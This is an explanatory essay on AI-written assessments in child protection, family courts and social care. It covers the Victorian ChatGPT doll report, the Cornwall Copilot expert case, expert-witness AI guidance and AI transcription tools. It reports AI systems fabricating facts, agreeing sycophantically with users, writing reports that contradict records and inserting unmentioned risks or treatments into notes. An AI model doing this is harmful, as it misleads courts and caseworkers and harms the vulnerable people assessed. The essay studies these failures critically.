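# AI-written assessments in justice, education and care that read well but lack grounds

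## What it means for an assessment to be ungrounded

An assessment is a written judgement about a person or an institution that supports a decision. Family courts rely on parenting assessments, schools on marks and support plans, and councils on care needs assessments when they decide how much help an older or disabled person will get. Many of the people who write these documents now draft and summarise with language models, which are AI systems trained to continue text. A statement in an assessment is grounded when it rests on evidence, a source or a weighing of the particular case that someone can produce and defend. Otherwise it is ungrounded, however well it reads. A surface check looks only at whether a document has the expected headings, a balanced tone, the right principles and no obvious errors, so it cannot distinguish grounded statements from ungrounded ones.

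Around September 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to draft a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later treated the same doll as a strength, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys" that supported the child's development. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, describes the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week after it went to court, a lawyer for the department noticed odd wording and a weak risk assessment, and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department withdrew the report and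 filed another, but its decisions about the child didn't change, and neither did the court's.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to look more professional, for instance by turning dot points into full paragraphs, and said they had checked that the output was relevant and made sense. Nobody could inspect what the worker had typed, so OVIC's attribution of the passage to ChatGPT is an inference, though a fair one. OVIC based it on the worker's admission and on its own view that no human practitioner would have written such a thing. It ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026. The department accepted that it had breached two privacy principles and maintained that the incident was isolated.

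The judgement that the doll counted in the parents' favour had no grounds, although the doll itself was real. OVIC classed the passage as inaccurate personal information, but the doll was in the case file, meaning all the material on the case, relevant or not. A checker who looked there for each object and event would have found it.

### How a language model drafts an assessment

Suppose a worker pastes some notes into a language model and asks for a parenting assessment under six headings. The model converts the notes and the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until the document is complete. It learns these probabilities in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of existing text. Fine-tuning, usually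 with people's ratings of its answers, then makes helpful replies more likely. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes a side effect of fine-tuning called sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user. Much of a draft will normally match the notes, because they make sentences that fit them far more probable, but the procedure doesn't require every sentence to be based on something in the notes.

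Fluency is easier for a language model to learn than accuracy, for a statistical reason. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared the task of producing valid statements with the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. They proved that a pre-trained model's error rate in producing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, less two correction terms that are small in the cases that matter. Valid statements are therefore hard to produce when they are hard to tell from invalid ones. A model learns grammar, spelling and politeness almost perfectly because they follow patterns that recur throughout text, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even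 if the training text contains no errors.

A model can learn the layout and tone of a care assessment from its training text, because thousands of documents share them. Whether one particular woman can get out of her bath will normally appear nowhere in that text, so it has to come from the notes. Where the notes have a gap, the model can leave it or fill it with something typical, and developers have tended to reward filling it. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by always answering. Kalai and colleagues report that, on one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything, got more than three quarters wrong, and still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made many fewer errors. An assessment form with a box under every heading probably creates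 the same pressure to answer.

A hallucination is content that a language model states as fact though nothing in its sources or in the world supports it. Models hallucinate less when they have the records, but they still do it. *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed AI agents in simulated public service jobs and compared the figures in their summaries and reports with the underlying files. Across the open-ended runs, 1.4% ended with a document that contradicted the records, but for Claude Sonnet 4 the share was 13.3%. In runs with a set task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote such a document 35% of the time. Both are 2025 models, and the figures checked were budgets and record counts, not facts about people. The test also counted only contradictions, so it would have missed a sentence that the files neither supported nor contradicted.

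People disagree about how much the mechanism implies about a model's ability to judge. The Victorian commissioner wrote that language models do not reason and only predict likely words. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further and argue that such systems form no beliefs and cannot monitor their own uncertainty. The claim about uncertainty is too strong, because Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point to experiments in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answer was accurate. They also observe that people, too, produce one word at a time. It is harder to determine whether reasons that look sound come from sound judgement or only imitate its wording, which philosophers call the facsimile problem. An assessor can establish that a sentence is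 ungrounded without solving this problem, by looking for what supports the sentence.

### Four kinds of statement and their grounds

*MedSWFlow* (2026), which describes a tool for drafting medical social work plans, notes that fluent professional text is now easy to generate, but a case plan needs more than coherent text. The planner has to turn referral information into priorities, goals, interventions and risks. Most assessments convert information in a similar way, and their statements fall into four kinds, each grounded differently.

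Claims about the person need support from the record, such as a visit note, a doctor's letter, a recording or the person's own words. Claims about rules and studies need the specific passage in the source that supports them. Weighing considerations requires saying which facts of this case count, in which direction, and why they outweigh the facts on the other side. A recommendation needs all of these, because it depends on the facts, rules and weighing that lead to it.

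The following case is invented. An assessor visits Mrs Hale, who is 81 and lives alone, and comes away with these notes:

> Fell x2 since Xmas, Sun + Wed. 2nd in bath, on floor 1 hr, couldn't reach phone. Daughter Tues + Fri, shopping. Doesn't want strangers in house. Meals: ran out of time.

The assessor pastes them into a language model and gets back:

> Mrs Hale has had two falls since Christmas. She can prepare simple meals independently. Under the council's falls policy, two falls within six months call for a home safety visit. Mrs Hale's wish for independence must be carefully balanced against her safety, and her daughter's regular support is a significant protective factor. Two visits a week from a care worker would therefore be proportionate.

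| Statement in the draft | Kind | What would ground it | What the assessor can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls since Christmas | Fact about the person | The record | The visit notes |
| Prepares simple meals | Fact about the person | The record | Nothing; the visit ended before they discussed meals |
| Two falls call for a safety visit | Rule | The policy, at the right paragraph | Nothing until someone opens the policy |
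| Independence balanced against safety; daughter a protective factor | Weighing | Reasons tied to Mrs Hale | A line that would fit almost any older person with a daughter |
| Two care visits a week | Recommendation | The facts, the rule and the weighing together | One grounded fact |

Most checkers would hope to catch the sentence about meals, but the weight the draft gives to the daughter's visits does more damage. The record shows that her daughter visits, though both falls happened on days when the daughter was not there. As with the doll, the draft gives unsupported weight to a real fact. It also leaves out the hour on the floor and softens "doesn't want strangers in house" into a wish for independence, which sounds compatible with having a care worker in her home.

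An assessor who weighed the options using the facts of the case might reason as follows. Mrs Hale's second fall was dangerous because she lay for an hour with no way of calling anyone. An alarm worn round her neck and a rail by the bath deal with that, and she can have both without regular visits from strangers. Two care visits a week would help only if she happened to fall during one of them. The recommendation therefore changes to an alarm and a rail. Someone may disagree, but they would at least know what reasoning they were disagreeing with.

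Language models are known to be weak at selecting relevant material. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that, in work with a large Canadian child welfare agency, language models helped trace themes through a family's case but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. A draft can therefore be accurate but focus on irrelevant information.

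An assessment can rest on the record without repeating it. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a study of how to evaluate AI-drafted medical notes, found that clinicians readily accept paraphrase and inference that an automatic judge with strict instructions may mark as hallucination. The clinicians' standard is better. "She could not summon help" appears nowhere in the notes on Mrs Hale, but anyone can infer it from the fact that she couldn't reach the phone. The assessor has to be able to show how such an inference follows from the record.

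### Ungrounded, false, biased, badly written

Suppose Mrs Hale does cook for herself every evening. The sentence about her meals is then true but still ungrounded, because nobody asked her. Researchers on automatic summarisation met this problem early, and as a result the word "hallucination" has two meanings. *FaithBench* (2024) explains that some authors use it for text that is false about the world and others for text that departs from its source. If the source describes water as having a smell, a summary containing "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful. Early systems produced few summaries of this kind. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that even the model that produced the most did so only 7.8% of the time.

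An assessment without grounds causes problems even when its conclusion is correct. Suppose two care visits a week turn out to be right for Mrs Hale. Her daughter still cannot challenge the decision, because there is no reasoning for her to examine. When Mrs Hale's health changes, the next assessor will not know which changes matter to the decision. A manager with fifty such assessments cannot tell which ones happen to be correct. Quattrociocchi and colleagues coined the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, and argue that it persists even when the output is accurate. Their argument on this point is persuasive, and it does not depend on their stronger claims about what models lack.

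A grounded statement can still be wrong. Mrs Hale told the assessor that her daughter comes on Tuesdays and Fridays, and the assessor wrote that down. Perhaps the daughter stopped coming in October and Mrs Hale was embarrassed to admit it. The statement would then be false, but the assessor did nothing improper in writing it. Because the notes show where it came from, someone can phone the daughter and correct it, along with whatever depended on it.

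An assessment is biased when it leans to one side. In a Texas lawsuit over a fatal factory explosion, an expert witness for the manufacturer 3M prompted an AI tool to "Show how 3M is 0% at fault", according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. His lawyer replied that the expert had reviewed thousands of pages of material and had not delegated his opinions to ChatGPT. Both accounts could be true. A text that leans heavily to one side but cites a real document for every sentence is biased, though its facts are grounded. A separate danger with such a prompt is that the AI writes reasons to fit the conclusion, and they would be just as fluent if the conclusion were different.

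As for bad writing, the notes on Mrs Hale are barely English, and they are the best-grounded text in the example.

### Boilerplate, before AI and since

Human assessors have always produced ungrounded text. A familiar example from care files is the line that a client "would benefit from increased social stimulation", which an assessor copies from one assessment to the next without ever asking whether this client likes company. It fails the same test as the draft about Mrs Hale.

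After the doll incident, senior staff at the Victorian department reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. They found signs of ChatGPT in 100, such as overly positive descriptions, American spelling and nonsensical references. These cases were only suspected, because the staff told OVIC that they often could not decide whether inappropriate content came from ChatGPT or from the unit's general poor practice, and different reviewers sometimes reached different conclusions. In the reviewers' view, none of the other cases had the same potential effect on the assessment of risk as the doll incident.

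AI increases the quantity of ungrounded text, because even boilerplate used to take the effort of finding and pasting it. The Victorian worker also admitted using ChatGPT on case notes, letters and two court reports, and said this had lasted about a month. Interviews with the worker's team indicated three to four months, possibly longer. In the second half of 2023, nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees opened the ChatGPT website, though the logs did not show what they used it for. The barrister Shan Parker describes a one-hour family court appointment that overran badly because a party without a lawyer had brought a questionnaire of several hundred questions, many apparently AI-generated. In Parker's account, the party at times could not explain the terms in the questions or their point.

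AI also makes assessments more polished. People take fluency and confidence as signs that a speaker knows the subject, which works reasonably well in conversation but badly for AI-written assessments. Parker recounts a final hearing at which a witness had used AI to prepare a statement. It looked coherent until cross-examination, when the witness could not properly explain significant parts of it. Courts have begun to react. *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which an English family court put no significant weight on the evidence of an expert who had let AI write an entire report from her notes.

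The Victorian report's polish revealed the use of AI, because its long words and elaborate linking phrases broke the department's own guide to plain court writing. That clue is unlikely to last, since trained reviewers already disagreed about text from 2023 and a user can now ask for the house style and local spelling in one line. Older clues are also disappearing. When assessors wrote everything themselves, a manager could tell from a half-empty "Meals" section that nobody had asked about meals.

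## Deciding which parts of an assessment AI may write

An organisation that lets its staff use AI on assessments has to decide which tasks to hand over. The tasks, roughly in order of how far they can change the result, are transcribing a visit, correcting spelling and grammar, arranging notes, summarising the case file, drafting the text, analysing the evidence and recommending a decision. Disputes concern the tasks between correcting spelling, which few people object to, and deciding where a child should live, which few would leave to a language model alone.

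Assessors decide for themselves how to use AI where no rule exists. Kennedys' *AI - the expectations for expert witnesses* describes a survey of UK expert witnesses, published in November 2025, in which 20% had used AI in that role, up from 9.31% a year earlier. Most of these users had used it for research, and others to rephrase their writing, check grammar or calculate results. Of all respondents, 89% wanted specific guidance. Within a year they had some guidance, and a family court had given little weight to the evidence of an expert who let AI do too much.

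### Cornwall Council v M and F

In September 2026 the Family Court in Truro heard Cornwall Council's application for care orders for three children. A court had found in April that the parents had subjected two of them and an older sibling to extensive physical abuse over a long period. The mother had since returned to her country of origin. The father, who was likely to face deportation, wanted relatives in that country to raise the children.

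An independent social worker, acting as an expert, wrote five assessments for the case, covering parenting and kinship (whether relatives can care for a child). According to The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026), using such an expert takes time and money, and courts usually give her conclusions considerable weight compared with those of the council's own social workers.

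Her first assessment didn't mention AI. In the second, in response to questions, she said she had used Microsoft's assistant Copilot to organise information and help with drafting. She said it had not generated evidence, analysed anything or formed conclusions, and that she had reviewed, amended and verified all the content. Two later reports nevertheless contained Copilot's remarks on its own drafts. In one, Copilot described a version as "about half the length" and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". In the other, it wrote that the wording "keeps the tone balanced and analytical". In the witness box she said that AI had generated the whole of one report from her notes, though the opinions in it were her own.

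The judge had no significant objection to Copilot transcribing the report writer's conversations or correcting her grammar and spelling, since it ran in a closed system and these uses carried little risk. He did object to generating entire reports. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, he accepted that the source material was hers and that she had not asked AI to write a report unaided, but the analysis, subheadings, layout and development of the argument had all come from the tool. Having heard her speak, he also found that the report's tone and language differed markedly from hers, which left a significant gap between the report and her own voice and opinion. The leftover remarks showed that she had not checked the text adequately. He described a sliding scale of AI use and accepted that help with presentation can be hard to tell from AI authorship.

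He reached this view under rules that predate the technology. An expert in family proceedings must identify whoever carried out any test, examination or interview used in the report, so that the court knows who is accountable. The judge thought AI could count as this kind of third-party involvement, depending on how the expert used it.

AI was only part of the reason the evidence carried little weight. The court also found that the expert's written and oral evidence lacked rigour and clarity of thought, and the reports had other faults that might have come from AI or from her notes. The case therefore does not settle how much weight a rigorous expert's evidence would lose if it were drafted the same way. The judge's comparison of voices is also of limited use for most care and school assessments, because they never lead to a hearing where the author speaks.

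### Two tests for acceptable use

The judge drew on guidance that a professional body for expert witnesses had issued that January. The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) classifies each use of AI by its purpose:

- **Prohibited** uses break the law, a contract or the expert's duty. Handing the whole job to an AI tool is an example.
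- **High-risk** uses include generating substantive content such as the opinion itself, carrying out material analysis that the opinion will rest on, and helping to form an opinion that is likely to have an important effect on someone's rights, health or finances.
- **Low-risk** uses include research, administrative tasks, summaries that are unlikely to amount to material analysis, and corrections of grammar, style or tone that leave the substance alone.

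Before using AI for a high-risk purpose, experts should tell the lawyers who instructed them and make sure nobody objects. A low-risk use may not need to be disclosed, but experts should be ready to explain it under cross-examination. They should also keep a written record of how they used the tool, including the prompts if the purpose is high-risk. A council or school assessor usually has no instructing lawyer, so it makes sense to tell the manager who commissions the assessment.

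Under this scheme, almost any AI help in forming the opinion in a parenting or care assessment is high-risk, because the opinion affects someone's rights or health. The low-risk list is the weak point, because experts decide for themselves whether a summary amounts to analysis and whether a change of tone has changed the substance. The Cornwall expert, for example, had assured everyone that Copilot did no analysis.

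The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, instead focused on the effect of using AI. Its working group had first proposed, in the *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), that litigators declare they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial, with no declaration needed for transcription or spell checking. The final report of 29 October 2026 changed the focus, and Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) quotes the group as concerned with "the result of such use", whatever the tool. One reason was practical. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) notes that AI is now part of so many products that people struggle to tell when they are using it, and that respondents to the consultation feared costly side disputes over how to classify tools.

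Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) gives the report's definitions of two effects AI can have on content. AI *generates* substantive content when it produces or modifies it, intentionally or not. It *influences* content when it "affects its selection, analysis, development or evaluation" without producing it. A witness of fact, someone who testifies to what they saw or did, would have to declare that AI had done neither. An expert could let AI do both, but would have to declare it and give the other side enough information to test the method, including the name of the tool where necessary.

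The two declarations differ because witnesses of fact and experts give different kinds of evidence. A witness of fact contributes what she remembers, and the council compares AI's influence on her memory to coaching. The Court of Appeal had dealt with an instance in June 2026, in the criminal case *R v FGD*. According to Reed Smith, an examination of the complainant's phone revealed AI-generated mock cross-examination questions with suggested answers, and the court held this impermissible. An expert, by contrast, contributes reasoning, which other people can test if they can see how she reached it.

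Assessors are often both witness and expert in the same document. In the invented case, the assessor who visited 81-year-old Mrs Hale is a witness to what Mrs Hale told her about the hour on the floor, and an expert of a sort on whether care visits would help. It would make sense to keep AI out of the account of the visit and to allow its help with the reasoning if that help is declared. Many organisations do nearly the opposite, letting a tool write up the visit and reserving only the conclusion for a person.

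The Civil Justice Council's recommendations are not in force and concern civil proceedings, so even if adopted they would not directly bind the family courts. They are still useful to anyone writing a policy. If Mrs Hale's assessor were preparing an expert's report, the two tests would probably classify her tasks as follows.

| Task given to AI | The Academy of Experts | Civil Justice Council | What could change for Mrs Hale |
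|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the visit | Probably low risk | No declaration, unless the tool alters what she said | A wrong or missing word |
| Correcting grammar and tone | Low risk if the substance survives | No declaration if the substance survives | "Doesn't want strangers in house" becomes a wish for independence |
| Putting events in date order | Low risk | Possibly influence | The reader notices, or misses, that both falls came on days without a visit from her daughter |
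| Summarising the notes | Low risk unless it amounts to material analysis | Influence, or generation if the report uses the summary | The hour on the floor drops out |
| Drafting the report from notes | High risk | Generation | Her daughter becomes "a significant protective factor" |
| Recommending support | High risk; prohibited if the expert hands over the whole job | Generation | Two care visits a week |

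The tests give the same result for the bottom rows and differ most over ordering and summarising. Lewis Silkin objects that "influence" could cover sensible uses, such as analysing interview transcripts or putting raw evidence in chronological order, and could deter people from using AI where it saves money. The objection is reasonable, because if nearly every use counts as influence, nearly every expert will declare it and the court will learn very little from the declaration. The Civil Justice Council recommends that the rules list the activities that can influence content. This would help, but it partly returns to classifying tasks, as the Academy does.

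Even so, AI can influence a text in ways that checking the final version for obvious mistakes will miss. The Society for Computers and Law (SCL) gives the example of an employee who asks an AI assistant to turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account. The employee supplies the facts, but the assistant might choose which events to emphasise, strengthen the causal language or add inferences.

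### Whether the original survives

The most widely praised use of AI in a family court was to rewrite a text that a judge had already finished. Judge Hesford's *Re B* (2026) concerned a girl who arrived at hospital at eight months old with a complex skull fracture. The hearing in Chester and Crewe took five days, and the papers ran to more than 2,600 pages. Both parents have learning difficulties. A psychologist put the mother's reading comprehension at about the level of an eleven-year-old and the father's at about that of an eight-year-old. After writing her judgment, Hesford used the judiciary's secure version of Copilot to produce a simplified summary and a bullet-point version, and she attached both to the judgment. All the advocates agreed that the summaries were immensely useful.

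Judges had simplified their decisions before. The Transparency Project recalls a 2016 judgment that Mr Justice Peter Jackson wrote in plain language for a mother with learning difficulties and her children, explaining even an emoji. Copilot makes this practical in ordinary cases. The parents in *Re B* were entitled to know what the court had decided about them, and they would have found the full judgment very hard to read.

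The summaries are good, but simplifying changed the meaning in places. Hesford found that the injury resulted from "an event involving one of the parents", and she could not rule out an unusual accident. The father had suggested that he blacked out while holding the baby. In the simplified summary, her finding became "one of the parents must have caused it". Hesford's own phrase "pool of possible perpetrators" can be read that way too, but the difference might well matter to a father who fainted.

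The summary also changes the standard of proof. Hesford was not satisfied on the balance of probabilities that anyone had inflicted the injury deliberately, which means nobody had shown that this was more likely than not. The summary says the court "could not be sure" that either parent meant to hurt the child. English criminal courts ask juries to be sure, but family courts require much less. A parent could therefore think the judge believed the injury was probably deliberate but wasn't certain. Near its end, though, the summary explains the balance of probabilities correctly.

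Neither change affected the decision, because Hesford had made it and set out her reasons before Copilot received the text. The differences can be found by comparing the two versions, as above, but the parents could hardly do this themselves. That is a good reason for a lawyer or an intermediary (a specialist who helps someone follow and take part in proceedings) to compare them before using the simple version.

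*Godwin v Godwin* shows the reverse situation. The witnesses were under an order to follow a practice direction that requires statements in their own words. CMS report that the judge could not be sure how AI had been used, or whether the words were the witnesses' own, and decided to treat their evidence with caution. Reed Smith say that, in general, a court may be unable to tell afterwards whether AI only polished the wording or influenced the substance. The Victorian privacy regulator had faced the same problem in the doll case, where nobody could inspect what the child protection worker had typed into ChatGPT. In *Abbott v MOD*, also in 2026, the High Court gave no weight to expert evidence that relied on an AI tool, because nobody could establish how the tool had reached its results.

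This uncertainty also harms honest witnesses. An assessor who used AI only to fix her spelling cannot prove it once her own draft is gone. The Academy's advice to keep records therefore helps her too. If she saves her notes, prompts and each output, a reader can see what the tool added and removed, and the argument over whether ordering counts as influence matters much less.

### Whether drafting can be separated from judging

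The Cornwall expert said that the conclusions were hers and AI only wrote them up. This is defensible, since senior doctors sign letters that juniors have drafted, and ministers give speeches that other people wrote. If she had already worked out what she thought and why, it is hard to see why it should matter that AI wrote the sentences.

Much depends on whether choosing the order, emphasis and subheadings is itself a form of assessment. Here are two passages that a model might write from the notes on Mrs Hale:

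> **Support network.** Mrs Hale's daughter visits every Tuesday and Friday and does her shopping. Mrs Hale has had two falls since Christmas.

> **Calling for help.** After her second fall since Christmas, Mrs Hale lay on the floor for an hour because she could not reach the phone. Both falls happened on days when her daughter does not visit.

The notes support every sentence in both passages. A manager who reads about a support network will probably feel reassured, while one who reads about summoning help will ask about an alarm. The heading determines which facts are grouped together, and their order determines which one the reader takes as the main point. In a case like this, whoever chooses the heading and the order also does much of the weighing of the facts.

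Copilot's stray remarks in the Cornwall reports support the same conclusion. Halving a report's length means leaving something out. The remarks also mention "clearly highlighting the changed circumstances", which is a choice of emphasis, and a kinship assessor has to judge how much a family's changed circumstances should count. Copilot's reasons for preferring its shorter version were mostly about how it would read. It said the version avoided advocacy, kept facts apart from analysis and would stand up to cross-examination. It also said the version "acknowledges the children's complexities", but that phrase would fit any three children in care.

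Not all editing is assessment. Correcting a misspelling doesn't change an assessment, and splitting a long sentence rarely does. Fixed headings leave the model less to decide than headings it chooses itself, because the council that designed the form has already decided which facts go together. As the Cornwall judge acknowledged, there is no obvious point between correcting spelling and adding new subheadings where editing stops being presentation and becomes assessment.

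The order of work is a firmer basis for deciding what AI may write. Hesford had settled and recorded her reasons before AI rewrote them, so a reader can treat the summary as presentation and correct it against the original. In Cornwall, the tool turned notes into a finished analysis, and the expert then agreed with it. She may have held all of those opinions already, but if she had not written them down, neither she nor the court could tell which ones came from the draft.

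Drafting also makes assessors think. An assessor writing about Mrs Hale's meals discovers that she never asked about them, and one justifying two care visits a week has to explain how those visits would help with Mrs Hale's falls. When a model writes the paragraph, the assessor loses this chance to notice gaps. An experienced assessor loses little by delegating the writing if she has already done this thinking on the drive back, but a new one probably loses more.

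### The case for drafting help

A policy that lets AI correct only spelling would give up most of the benefits of drafting help. The clearest benefit is time, since an assessor who spends an hour less on typing can use it for another visit. Pilots can easily measure the hours saved, but that figure alone cannot show whether assessors typed less or thought less about the case. To find out, someone has to check the grounds for each statement in a sample of the assessments.

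Judges and senior lawyers have been fairly welcoming of AI. In *D (a child) (recusal)*, reported by the Law Gazette, the judge said that AI can help litigants and lawyers who use it properly and responsibly, but warned about invented cases. Lord Neuberger, a former President of the UK Supreme Court, goes further in his foreword to the Academy's guidance, where he expects that people will soon be criticised for not having used AI, at least in some areas of work.

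Fairness is also a reason to let staff write with AI. People judge writers by their fluency, so managers and courts may discount sound reasoning from an assessor with dyslexia because of her spelling, or from a social worker who trained in Polish because of her English. Someone with a hand condition may leave things out of a record because typing hurts. AI can help these staff produce documents that are closer to what they think, which also helps the families who have to read them.

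The Cornwall judge's comparison of how an assessor spoke with how her report read could be unfair to second-language speakers. They will sound different in the witness box from their corrected reports, but this is no evidence that the opinions came from elsewhere. Parker draws a better distinction in *Whose Words Are They Anyway?*, between AI that helps someone communicate what they already understand and AI that supplies the substance of their case. A list of banned tools does not separate these uses, but asking the assessor to explain her reasons, in whatever English she has, can help to do so.

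Gowling WLG explain that a translated witness statement in court must come with the original-language document and a human translator's certificate of accuracy, and that the Civil Justice Council wants the rules to make clear that this covers AI translations too. An assessor who needs help with English could similarly keep her own version next to the polished one.

For Mrs Hale, her own version could be as short as this:

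> The main danger is that she can't call for help after a fall. I recommend a neck alarm and a bath rail. I don't recommend care visits, because a carer is unlikely to be there when she falls and she doesn't want strangers in. We didn't discuss meals, so I need to phone her.

These lines take perhaps three minutes to type or dictate, and spelling doesn't matter. The assessor can then ask a language model to turn them and her visit notes into a report under the council's headings, telling it to add no reasons and to leave "Meals" open. If the draft recommends two care visits a week, she or her manager can see at once that the recommendation isn't hers.

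## Checking statements about a person against the record

Mrs Hale's assessor can check a draft against her visit notes because she wrote them herself. In many councils, software now writes the notes. A transcription tool records a meeting, turns the speech into text and usually drafts a summary or fills in a form from it. Imogen Parker (2026) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that researches how AI affects society, reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. In a lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), a judge said that family court documents often contain AI-generated text, partly because social workers use transcription tools. Anyone who checks an assessment against notes like these may be comparing one AI draft with another.

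### From the conversation to the form

At the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who directs social work for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, described his council's tool, Magic Notes, as a Dictaphone with a typist built in. He admitted the comparison was clumsy, and it covers only part of what such tools do. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *Your AI scribe is doing three things at once*, count at least three functions in the tools that psychiatrists use. The judge in the Cornwall case accepted Copilot as a transcriber, but tools of this kind also select and rewrite what they transcribe.

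The process starts with a recording, often from a phone on the table. The microphone misses anything unspoken, such as an empty fridge or a glance at a partner, and picks up little of use when a large family is shouting or a hospital ward is noisy. Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of these tools, told the webinar that some social workers dictate their notes in the car instead of recording the visit, for instance when someone did not want a recording. Because that audio contains only what the worker remembered, the file should make clear that it cannot show what the person said.

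Speech recognition then turns the sound into words. The University of York explains that the software needs a model of a language's sounds and a model of how they combine, so it can misidentify a sound or predict the wrong word. Bruff pointed to academic evidence that the tools can do worse with some accents, with speech impediments and with people whose first language isn't English. NYU warns its researchers that the tools sometimes attribute words to the wrong speaker or add text that was not in the audio. In a parenting assessment, a threat made by the father could be attributed to the mother. At this stage the recording and the transcript both exist, so anyone who doubts a line of the transcript can check it against the recording.

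Newer tools use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and Imogen Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, describes them as far more accurate. When the audio is poor or a silence runs long, however, these tools fill the gap with a guess at what the speaker said. In Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE describes this as a hallucination risk that comes from a design choice, because the same feature makes both plausible text and fabrication more likely. Readers are less likely to question a sensible sentence than a garbled word. Unless the tool marks its guesses, readers can identify them only by checking the audio.

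An hour of talk runs to perhaps 8,000 words and a case note to a few hundred, and the template largely determines what the note includes. Morgan finds that Magic Notes' general meeting template keeps remarks about the weather and the Liverpool result, while the template for a formal supervision record drops them. His council gave the developer 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes to imitate. This helps, but the people who write a template can't know in advance which remark will matter. Bruff heard of a record that mentioned things like the weather or a pet when the worker needed it to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. Whatever the note leaves out is still in the transcript, for as long as the transcript is kept.

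Finally, the text goes into a form. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* explains that some tools generate documents already formatted for a public body's systems. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes a process in which the worker pastes the summary into the case system. A form may have boxes for subjects that never came up, and a model can fill them anyway. A lawyer at Browne Jacobson was concerned to read that staff were using AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans, because the AI might then be deciding some of the detail of a person's care. In Dumfries and Galloway, the developer deletes its copy of the meeting within 90 days, or sooner if staff ask, leaving only the form and people's memories.

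### What social workers reported

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its study, also called *Scribe and prejudice?*, in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on adult social care, says the interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025.

Almost all the social workers reported meaningful benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. Some halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one who no longer opens a laptop at weekends, and mentions another who could see four times as many people a month. Several felt more present in meetings because they weren't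 taking notes. Some said the tool recorded information they might otherwise forget, which could make assessments better grounded. The notes from Mrs Hale's first visit come to about thirty words, while a recording would have kept her whole account of the hour she spent on the floor.

The most serious error was in a draft that indicated suicidal thoughts when the client had "at no point" mentioned them. The social worker noticed the error and removed it before the note reached the council's system. The charity CARE (2026) wrote that false warnings of this kind had appeared in official records, which goes further than Bruff's account of the case.

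Less dramatic errors did get into files. One social worker had seen a child's file that included wrong names and someone's chat about their cat, after a colleague had not proofread it properly. Another said that transcriptions often included "gibberish". Several found the drafts academic, formal and less person-centred, and one described how the tool referred to children in her care as horrific.

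Interviews can establish that a kind of error happens and how people miss it, but not how often it happens. Social workers can report only the errors they noticed. None of those interviewed thought AI errors remained in their own records, yet some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' work, so some people are probably too confident. The interviewees had also all chosen or agreed to talk about the tools, which most of them liked. Councils could measure error rates, but Bruff found that their evaluations tend to focus on time saved. Imogen Parker adds that buyers have no detailed comparison of the tools on accuracy or bias. Outside social care, the Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) mapped 45 tools in use or development in UK administrative, civil and family justice, and found public evaluations for only a small minority.

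### Measured error rates

Ontario, Canada, has tested similar tools in medicine. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the province's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 products that the government had approved for healthcare providers to buy. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), each product processed two simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient.

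All 20 AI scribes had at least one problem. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine fabricated information and added suggestions to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) puts the share with incomplete documentation or omissions at 30%. That figure probably depends on a narrow definition, because 17 of the 20 products missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one conversation.

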